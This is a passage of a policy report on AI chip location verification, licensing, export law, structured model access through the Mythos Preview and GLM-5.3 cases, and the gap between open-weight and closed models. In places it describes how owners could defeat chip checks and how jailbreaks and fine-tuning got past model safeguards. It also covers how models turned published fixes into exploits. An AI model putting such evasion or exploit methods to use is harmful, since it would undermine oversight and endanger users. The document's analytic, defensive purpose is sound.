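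*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contains the best-known design. Ansari reports that it called for several dozen landmark servers and estimated the cost at less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Even the higher estimate is trivial for an industry in which one alleged smuggling scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers.

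The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the method, puts its median accuracy at about 60 miles. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but a chip close to a border could be on either side. The method can't distinguish between neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting them over the internet.

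### What the trials have shown

Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as reference points. The demonstration showed that a chip already on the market can identify itself and answer timed messages, and that a regulator might not need to build its own network of servers. An automated, secure version would still need an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A small prototype is weak evidence of how the method would perform across millions of chips or against an owner determined to cheat.

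*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested a related method on rented chips that offered no access to a built-in key. The method, meant for hosts who cooperate, identifies each chip by small physical differences in its hardware and then times its replies. It located a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, to within 79 km in a region with many landmark servers, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest suitable landmark was farther away. Placing the landmark servers well may therefore matter more than improving the chip.

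An uncooperative owner might try to extract a chip's key so that a device in a permitted country could answer location checks in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to do this, and propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics. In small tests, their prototype recognised up to 100% of the chips it had seen before. The method would need much larger tests, because one that confuses one chip in a thousand could perform perfectly on a few dozen chips and still produce thousands of errors across a national registry.

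Inspectors can make such deception riskier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining timed replies with a few inspections.

### Permits that run out

Offline licensing requires a chip's owner to keep renewing a permit to use it. Each permit covers a set number of operations, which the chip counts. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until the owner supplies a new permit signed by the licensing authority. If each permit covered 10^21 FLOP, an H100 running at a third of its peak speed would use one up in about five weeks. A smuggler who couldn't renew the permit would therefore have at most about five weeks of use at that rate.

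The engineer James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks permits and controls a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari's summary, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block also generates random numbers for checking permits, which prevents an owner from reusing an old permit. The design has plenty of redundancy, but the blocks are physically exposed, with no single protective boundary around them.

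A cheaper version would adapt counters already in H100s. The research organisation RAND has described a scheme that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features on a similar principle. But Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the existing counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A regulator would also have to prevent the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the restriction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but probably not enough, so new chips may be necessary.

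Licensing also gives the issuer great power over other countries, since it can shut down a foreign data centre by withholding licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement, including what should happen to a hospital's computers if the governments can't agree.

### Limits on linking chips

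The chips that train a large model exchange data constantly. A chip could restrict those exchanges so that its owner could use it in a small group but not in a large cluster. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would let chips communicate quickly within an approved group and limit them to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. Chips with such a limit don't exist yet, and Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would block frontier training without restricting other scientific computing.

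Distributed training, which is spread across separate sites, weakens the idea further. It usually uses methods that let each site work independently for longer before sharing its results. A model with 10 billion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, so exchanging all the parameters once at 1 gigabyte a second takes 20 seconds. If a training step takes two seconds, chips that exchange parameters after every step spend about 90% of their time waiting, compared with 2% if they exchange them every 500 steps. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. Frontier models are much larger, and these methods may work less well for them, but a limit designed today would have to hold against methods several years more advanced.

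### Records of what a chip has done

Attested workload records are signed statements about the work a chip performed. An H100 has an isolated area that can protect a computation even from the machine's owner, and the chip can produce a signed report that it is running approved firmware. In principle, a developer could use such reports to show that it ran a particular safety test, or that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, without revealing the model. But the current protected areas Ansari reviewed cover work on one chip at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands together. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around similar protected areas in Intel's ordinary processors.

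Yonadav Shavit has proposed checking a whole training run by sampling it. Firmware would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Inspectors could later take records from a few chips and check them against the developer's account of the training. Since the developer might not want to hand over its model, the check would run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

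### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. The design puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and all data going in or out. That processor could count FLOP, sign records, limit communication or require a licence, and an update could change the rules it enforces after the chip is sold. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses.

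*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the device contact the landmark servers itself, possibly without identifying itself, and then report only that it is in a permitted area. This could also help with privacy, because the owner would not have to reveal even an approximate location.

The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. Passing everything through one processor also creates a single point of failure. The effect on the chip's speed is still unknown and will probably matter a good deal to buyers.

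### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or production system, while "near-term" ones need only further engineering. Those graded "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to implementation.

| Mechanism | Purpose | What it would take | Ansari's grade |
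|---|---|---|---|
| Location by timed replies | Detection | Firmware update; prototype exists on the H100 | Near-term |
| Location with strong tamper resistance | Detection | New silicon | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Prevention | Firmware for a weak version, new silicon for a strong one | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking, built into chips | Prevention | New silicon | Speculative |
| Attested workload records | Detection | Partly present on the H100; needs to cover whole clusters | Requires R&D |
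| FlexHEG | Both | New silicon and a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D |

None of these gets the top grade, which goes mostly to administrative mechanisms such as cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls.

*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about chips that a regulator already controls. If every known chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs to compensate for weaknesses in the chips, and can cut the power if all else fails. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Existing chips in unknown locations are the hardest problem, and a mechanism inside the chip solves it only if the owner installs it and lets the chip communicate.

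### Estimates of smuggling

Today, location checks would mainly help enforce American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

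Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each handles, and gives a median of 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both intervals span roughly a factor of ten.

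Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations, most of which no court has yet tested. Other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) argues that location verification would help to stop smuggling and provide better data on its scale.

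Smugglers usually buy through a shell company or distributor in a third country, then relabel the chips and ship them on. Sellers therefore often have valid paperwork for a customer that later disappears. Under a system of timed replies, the smuggled chips would stop replying or reply too slowly soon after leaving the declared site. Officials could then block the buyer's next order. This would help most against large schemes with repeated shipments, and less against someone who buys 50 chips once.

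### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Act would require high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. As introduced, the Act allowed 180 days after enactment for implementation.

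The Act allows a choice of inspections, statements by companies or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Data centres with no outside connection could use inspections instead of timed signals. But a company's own statement offers little protection when a buyer has deceived the company, so the Act's effect will depend heavily on what the Commerce Department accepts.

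On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which would help officials find illegal chip sales, was not yet law, but its prospects were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series.

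### Objections, and Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that adding either would be a bad idea. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor gives someone hidden access. The company worries that foreign customers will not trust hardware that reports to the United States. Critics quoted by Transformer warn that the requirement could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still far behind in quality and scale.

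Supporters reply that the Act does not require this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes is narrower. Under that clause, the Act can't be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Officials therefore can't use the Act to demand one, but the clause doesn't appear to stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. The clause also rules out mandatory offline licensing under the Act, so the Act can rely only on detection.

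The supporters' case on privacy is stronger. Timed replies don't reveal the data a chip is processing or its exact location, and under the Act companies, not the government, would show where their chips are. Some security risk remains, because any new firmware or connection gives attackers another target. The size of that risk depends on the software, which outside experts would need to examine.

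The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the method would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and nobody put it in writing, but the company's behaviour since then supports Foster's account.

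Nvidia introduced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as optional for customers. It collects data on power use, temperature and faults. Converge Digest explains that it also checks cryptographically whether a chip is running approved firmware. The part that runs on customers' machines is open source, so customers can see what it collects.

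On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool monitors about 0.5% of them.

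Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and no list of the chips covered. The signed checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100, although researchers have shown that the H100 can sign timed replies. The tool also cannot identify who is renting a chip. The Commerce Department tried to address that gap in November with rules on remote access, which also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

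### How much time the mechanisms could buy

Estimates of how soon location checks could start range from months to years. According to Transformer, IAPS thinks deployment could take as little as six months, and a former Intel firmware engineer says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the update would not be much work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates the method as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. The shorter estimate seems reasonable for a basic export check. Checks for a treaty between rivals would need stronger protection against cheating, so they would probably take two to four years.

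Mechanisms built into new chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years until enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Even if algorithmic progress slowed to 3x per year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over that time. A limit designed for today's training runs would be far too loose by the time it took effect.

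Chips sold before then would keep working without the mechanism. They become less useful for matching the frontier, because the world's stock of AI compute is growing quickly. If it grows 4.1x a year, as Kumar and Manning project, today's chips will make up about 6% of the total in two years. But the old chips become more useful for reaching a fixed dangerous capability, because the compute it requires falls over time. A thousand untracked H100s running at a third of their peak can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a hundred of them could reach the same capability next year, and ten could the year after.

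A regulator that loses track of 1% of chips may therefore be doing well at first but badly two years later. The untracked share is probably already above 1%. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company that owns them, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Distributed training makes these chips easier to hide, because satellites are unlikely to find a hundred ordinary buildings with 100 H100s each. Location checks on registered chips would still work no matter how widely the owner spread them.

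The mechanisms also apply only to chips whose makers install them. American rules can bind Nvidia and AMD, but a Chinese manufacturer has no reason to report its chips' locations to Washington. China has reportedly planned to triple its AI chip production in a year. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. No update from Nvidia would affect those chips. Ansari warns that the world's dependence on a few chipmakers, which makes hardware controls possible, may end before the more ambitious mechanisms are ready.

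Epoch AI's central estimate is that a third of China's compute was smuggled. Perfect location enforcement would have left China with two-thirds as much compute, so it would have needed a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency to reach the same capability. By a rough calculation, that takes about two months if efficiency improves 10x per year, and about four and a half months at 3x. If half of China's compute was smuggled, the delay would be between three and a half and seven and a half months. The true effect could be larger, because smugglers favour Nvidia's best chips, which are especially useful for large training runs. It could also be smaller, because Chinese companies could have rented more chips abroad. Losing access to smuggled chips could delay a small group without government help for much longer, unless the group could download a suitable model and run it on a few chips bought legally.

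## Structured access in practice: cases of limited release

Chip controls can do little once anyone can download a capable model. Structured access prevents the download. The best recent evidence of how well it works is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model nearly as good at building attacks.

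### Use without possession

Because the developer keeps the weights, people can use a model without possessing it. *Structured access* distinguishes controls on use, which limit what a person may do with the model, from controls on modification, which stop that person from removing those limits by retraining the model or working out how it was built.

Hosting also lets a developer give users different levels of access. The public might get a version that refuses most hacking requests, while a security firm that has proved its identity and described its work gets one that accepts them. Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that, besides monitoring users and fixing faults, a host can limit the rate of requests or withdraw the model. Hosted models can still be tampered with. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's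 safety training through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But the provider could detect such an attack and close the account.

Staged release resembles structured access at first, but it ends with the developer publishing the full weights. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version and releasing the full weights about nine months later. Shevlane does not count this as structured access. Each stage released a model permanently, so OpenAI controlled only the timing.

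### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

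By then Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, which revealed no details but would let it prove later what it had known.

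A rival to Mythos Preview appeared after 23 days. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation, published by AISI on 30 April, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and took over the same simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The second model was evidently OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI names alongside Mythos Preview as one of the two large jumps that month. The model was also closed, so its developer could still decide who used it and how.

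On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, according to mythos.one, Anthropic released two successors. Fable 5 was open to the public but passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 lifted some of those limits for trusted partners. The date a model becomes "generally available" could therefore mean when the public can use it under safeguards or when they can download it.

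| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI reports similar results for a rival closed model | 23 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected security partners | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the GLM-5.3 weights | 143 |

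Until GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only closed models had this ability. In one comparison reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that the similarly capable models they had expected "have now arrived".

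### The June suspension

In June a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that led a model to look for and fix software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it. Researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", and Anthropic accepted conditions that included reporting malicious activity.

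Riegler and colleagues treat the quick reversal as evidence that restrictions on a single model buy little time, but it is weak evidence, since the government changed its mind after a test, not because the capability had spread. The episode is better evidence that hosting a model preserves the power to withdraw it. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and later switched them back on, which nobody could do with published weights. The drawback was that defenders lost access too.

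The dispute was partly about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge rated an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, as compromised in 40% of 225 attacks. One of the researchers then read the answers counted as successes and found no usable harmful content. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result. A regulator with such a scale might have settled the dispute without a suspension.

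### OpenAI's wider circle and Z.ai's two weeks

OpenAI has also given special access to vetted defenders, but to a larger group. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which offers qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version enhanced for security work. The company called this "controlled acceleration" and proposed extending it to partners in allied democracies. On 6 October, Anthropic also widened access, replacing its short list with an expanded verification program. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, each offering Anthropic's latest models with fewer automatic blocks. Glasswing members move into a tier called Specialized Access.

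Z.ai's restriction was temporary. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. Z.ai accurately called this a "staged approach to release" in a statement that traeai reproduces. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this approach with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

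Two weeks is long enough to evaluate a model and fix a few urgent flaws, but too short for most organisations to search their own software. The controls also often failed afterwards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. The result matters less than it seems because someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can remove refusals with a little fine-tuning.

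### What defenders did with the time

Firefox is the clearest success. Willison (2026) quotes the browser's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who announced in April that one release contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Holley concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

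Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has its own security engineers and can ship updates directly to its users. Few software projects have either advantage. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and only 97 were confirmed patched.

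That is about 6%, or two fixes a day since the launch. At the same pace, maintainers would have fixed about 300 of the 1,596 by the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The true number was probably higher, because many of the reports must have been only days or weeks old in May, and the count excludes what partners fixed in their own products. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and they don't have more time for repairs when a model finds flaws faster.

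The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His complaint about secrecy is fair, and vetted access makes the problem worse. The comparison with other models is harder to settle. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Mozilla's 271 fixes were ten times what a different Claude model had found in an earlier Firefox version. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both a more capable model and much better techniques for directing it and filtering its output.

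### Attacks built from published fixes

A security fix protects users only once they install it, and it can help attackers before then. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships them, without saying which ones fix security flaws. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Exploiting this gap used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

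*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested how well GLM-5.3 could do this work. Given only information that was public when each version came out, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file from the visitor's computer. An attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards intervened. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the model worked without human help after the first instruction.

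The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 never broke into it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make the next attack harder.

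Even so, the result means that updates need to arrive faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes appear in the code at random times and go out with the next weekly update, they wait three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit would have it ready before the update for about 71% of usable fixes. For an attacker who needs 12 hours, the figure is about 93%. Many users then take days more to install the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the public release sooner.

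Keeping source code secret offers only partial protection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced eight complete attacks. It also produced eight from 18 Firefox patches. Each of the thousands of repairs that Glasswing prompted could therefore help an attacker find the flaw it fixes, and the head start could leave some users worse off if they don't install the fixes.

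None of these attacks harmed anyone. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This suggests that the first weeks brought no wave of obvious disasters, but it is weak evidence about quieter intrusions, because victims often discover them months later and can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

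### Would a weaker model have done as well?

Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting one model misses much of the danger, because hacking ability depends on the whole system of model, tools and instructions. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a very small open-weight model of 1.2 billion parameters. A scaffold gave the model hand-written search patterns, prepared test inputs and automatic crash detection, and together they found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to the right line for two.

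This striking gap doesn't show that a weak model in a good scaffold can replace a strong one. The conventional tools did nearly all the work, and another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model. The researchers had also refined the scaffold over five versions against those same nine flaws. They present the experiment as a case study of how evaluations credit a model with its scaffold's ability, and it is convincing on that point.

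Better support for the objection comes from AgentFlow, a system they cite that automatically searches for good scaffolds. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 chips for a week, about 32,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $97,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A well-funded attacker could therefore have done some of what Mythos Preview did without access to it. The restriction mattered more for people who lacked that money or the skill to build such a system. Riegler and colleagues accept this but consider it largely irrelevant, because policy mainly targets states and organised criminals, and a scaffold becomes available to everyone once somebody publishes it.

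### Who gets through the door

Vetted access favours organisations that a developer already knows and trusts. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the members of the first Glasswing cohort were mostly big American firms, while hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often run old systems with few security staff. Shevlane acknowledges a related objection, that structured access concentrates control over AI in the companies that host it. Toh and Jain propose that regulators or an independent standards body decide who qualifies for each tier, but their proposal is untested.

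It makes sense to start with large suppliers because a repair to Linux or Firefox can protect millions of people who never had access to the model, and a small hospital could not have written that repair. But the hospital still has to install it without disrupting its equipment, and access to Mythos Preview would not help much with that. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to choose which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. One American program is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. This work takes years, much longer than the Glasswing window, which lasted months.

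### Distillation and theft

Theft of the weights would end the window at once. Distillation is slower, but Ee and Kraprayoon call it profoundly difficult to stop. A host can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns, but a patient competitor can spread its requests over many accounts. Each new partner adds people and machines that could leak answers or access, so the expansion to about 200 organisations brought in more defenders but weakened security somewhat.

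A competitor may not need to do either. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. That method requires computing power and suitable exercises, but not a stolen model. Perfect security at Anthropic would therefore probably not have extended the window much.

### How much of the delay to credit

The GLM-5.3 weights were released 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but how much of that delay the restriction caused depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, everyone could have had the model immediately, so withholding them delayed open access by nearly 143 days. If it had instead sold access to the public with safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 in June, GLM-5.3 would probably have appeared at about the same time. In that case, limiting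 access to a vetted list provided at most 63 days of extra protection, and only against people who could have got past those safeguards.

Firefox shows that a prepared organisation can use a few months well, and GLM-5.3 shows that keeping a model closed does not guarantee that its abilities stay exclusive for years. But a single case cannot establish how long such a window typically lasts or how many attacks the restriction prevented. It also does not transfer easily to other dangers. A software company can repair a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines, but defences against a new biological threat could take years to build, so an equally long restriction on the model that made the threat possible could end before they were ready.

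## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by 143 days. Researchers have measured the capability lag for many other models, and most of their estimates for 2026 lie between two and ten months.

### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between the earliest closed model that scored at least as well and the public release of the open model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

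The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. They don't show how long the newest closed model will keep its lead, which a restriction on that model depends on. The two can differ a good deal. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.0 on its general index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, at 151.6. Open-weight models took more than eight months to reach GPT-5's level. But the usual method gives a lag of only five months,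 because it compares K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and slightly stronger closed model.

### General ability

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (the detailed estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). At times the gap closed completely. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

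Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. This doesn't show that the lag had grown since the first study, because that study averaged over levels of ability and the newer one averaged over days.

The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher central score, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is roughly seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month figure.

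Other general measures give similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that June 2026 model about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Such forecasts call for caution. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* made a similar prediction from another index, but on that date Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

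### Hacking

Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the best public evidence on the gap between open and closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, at four levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

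The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

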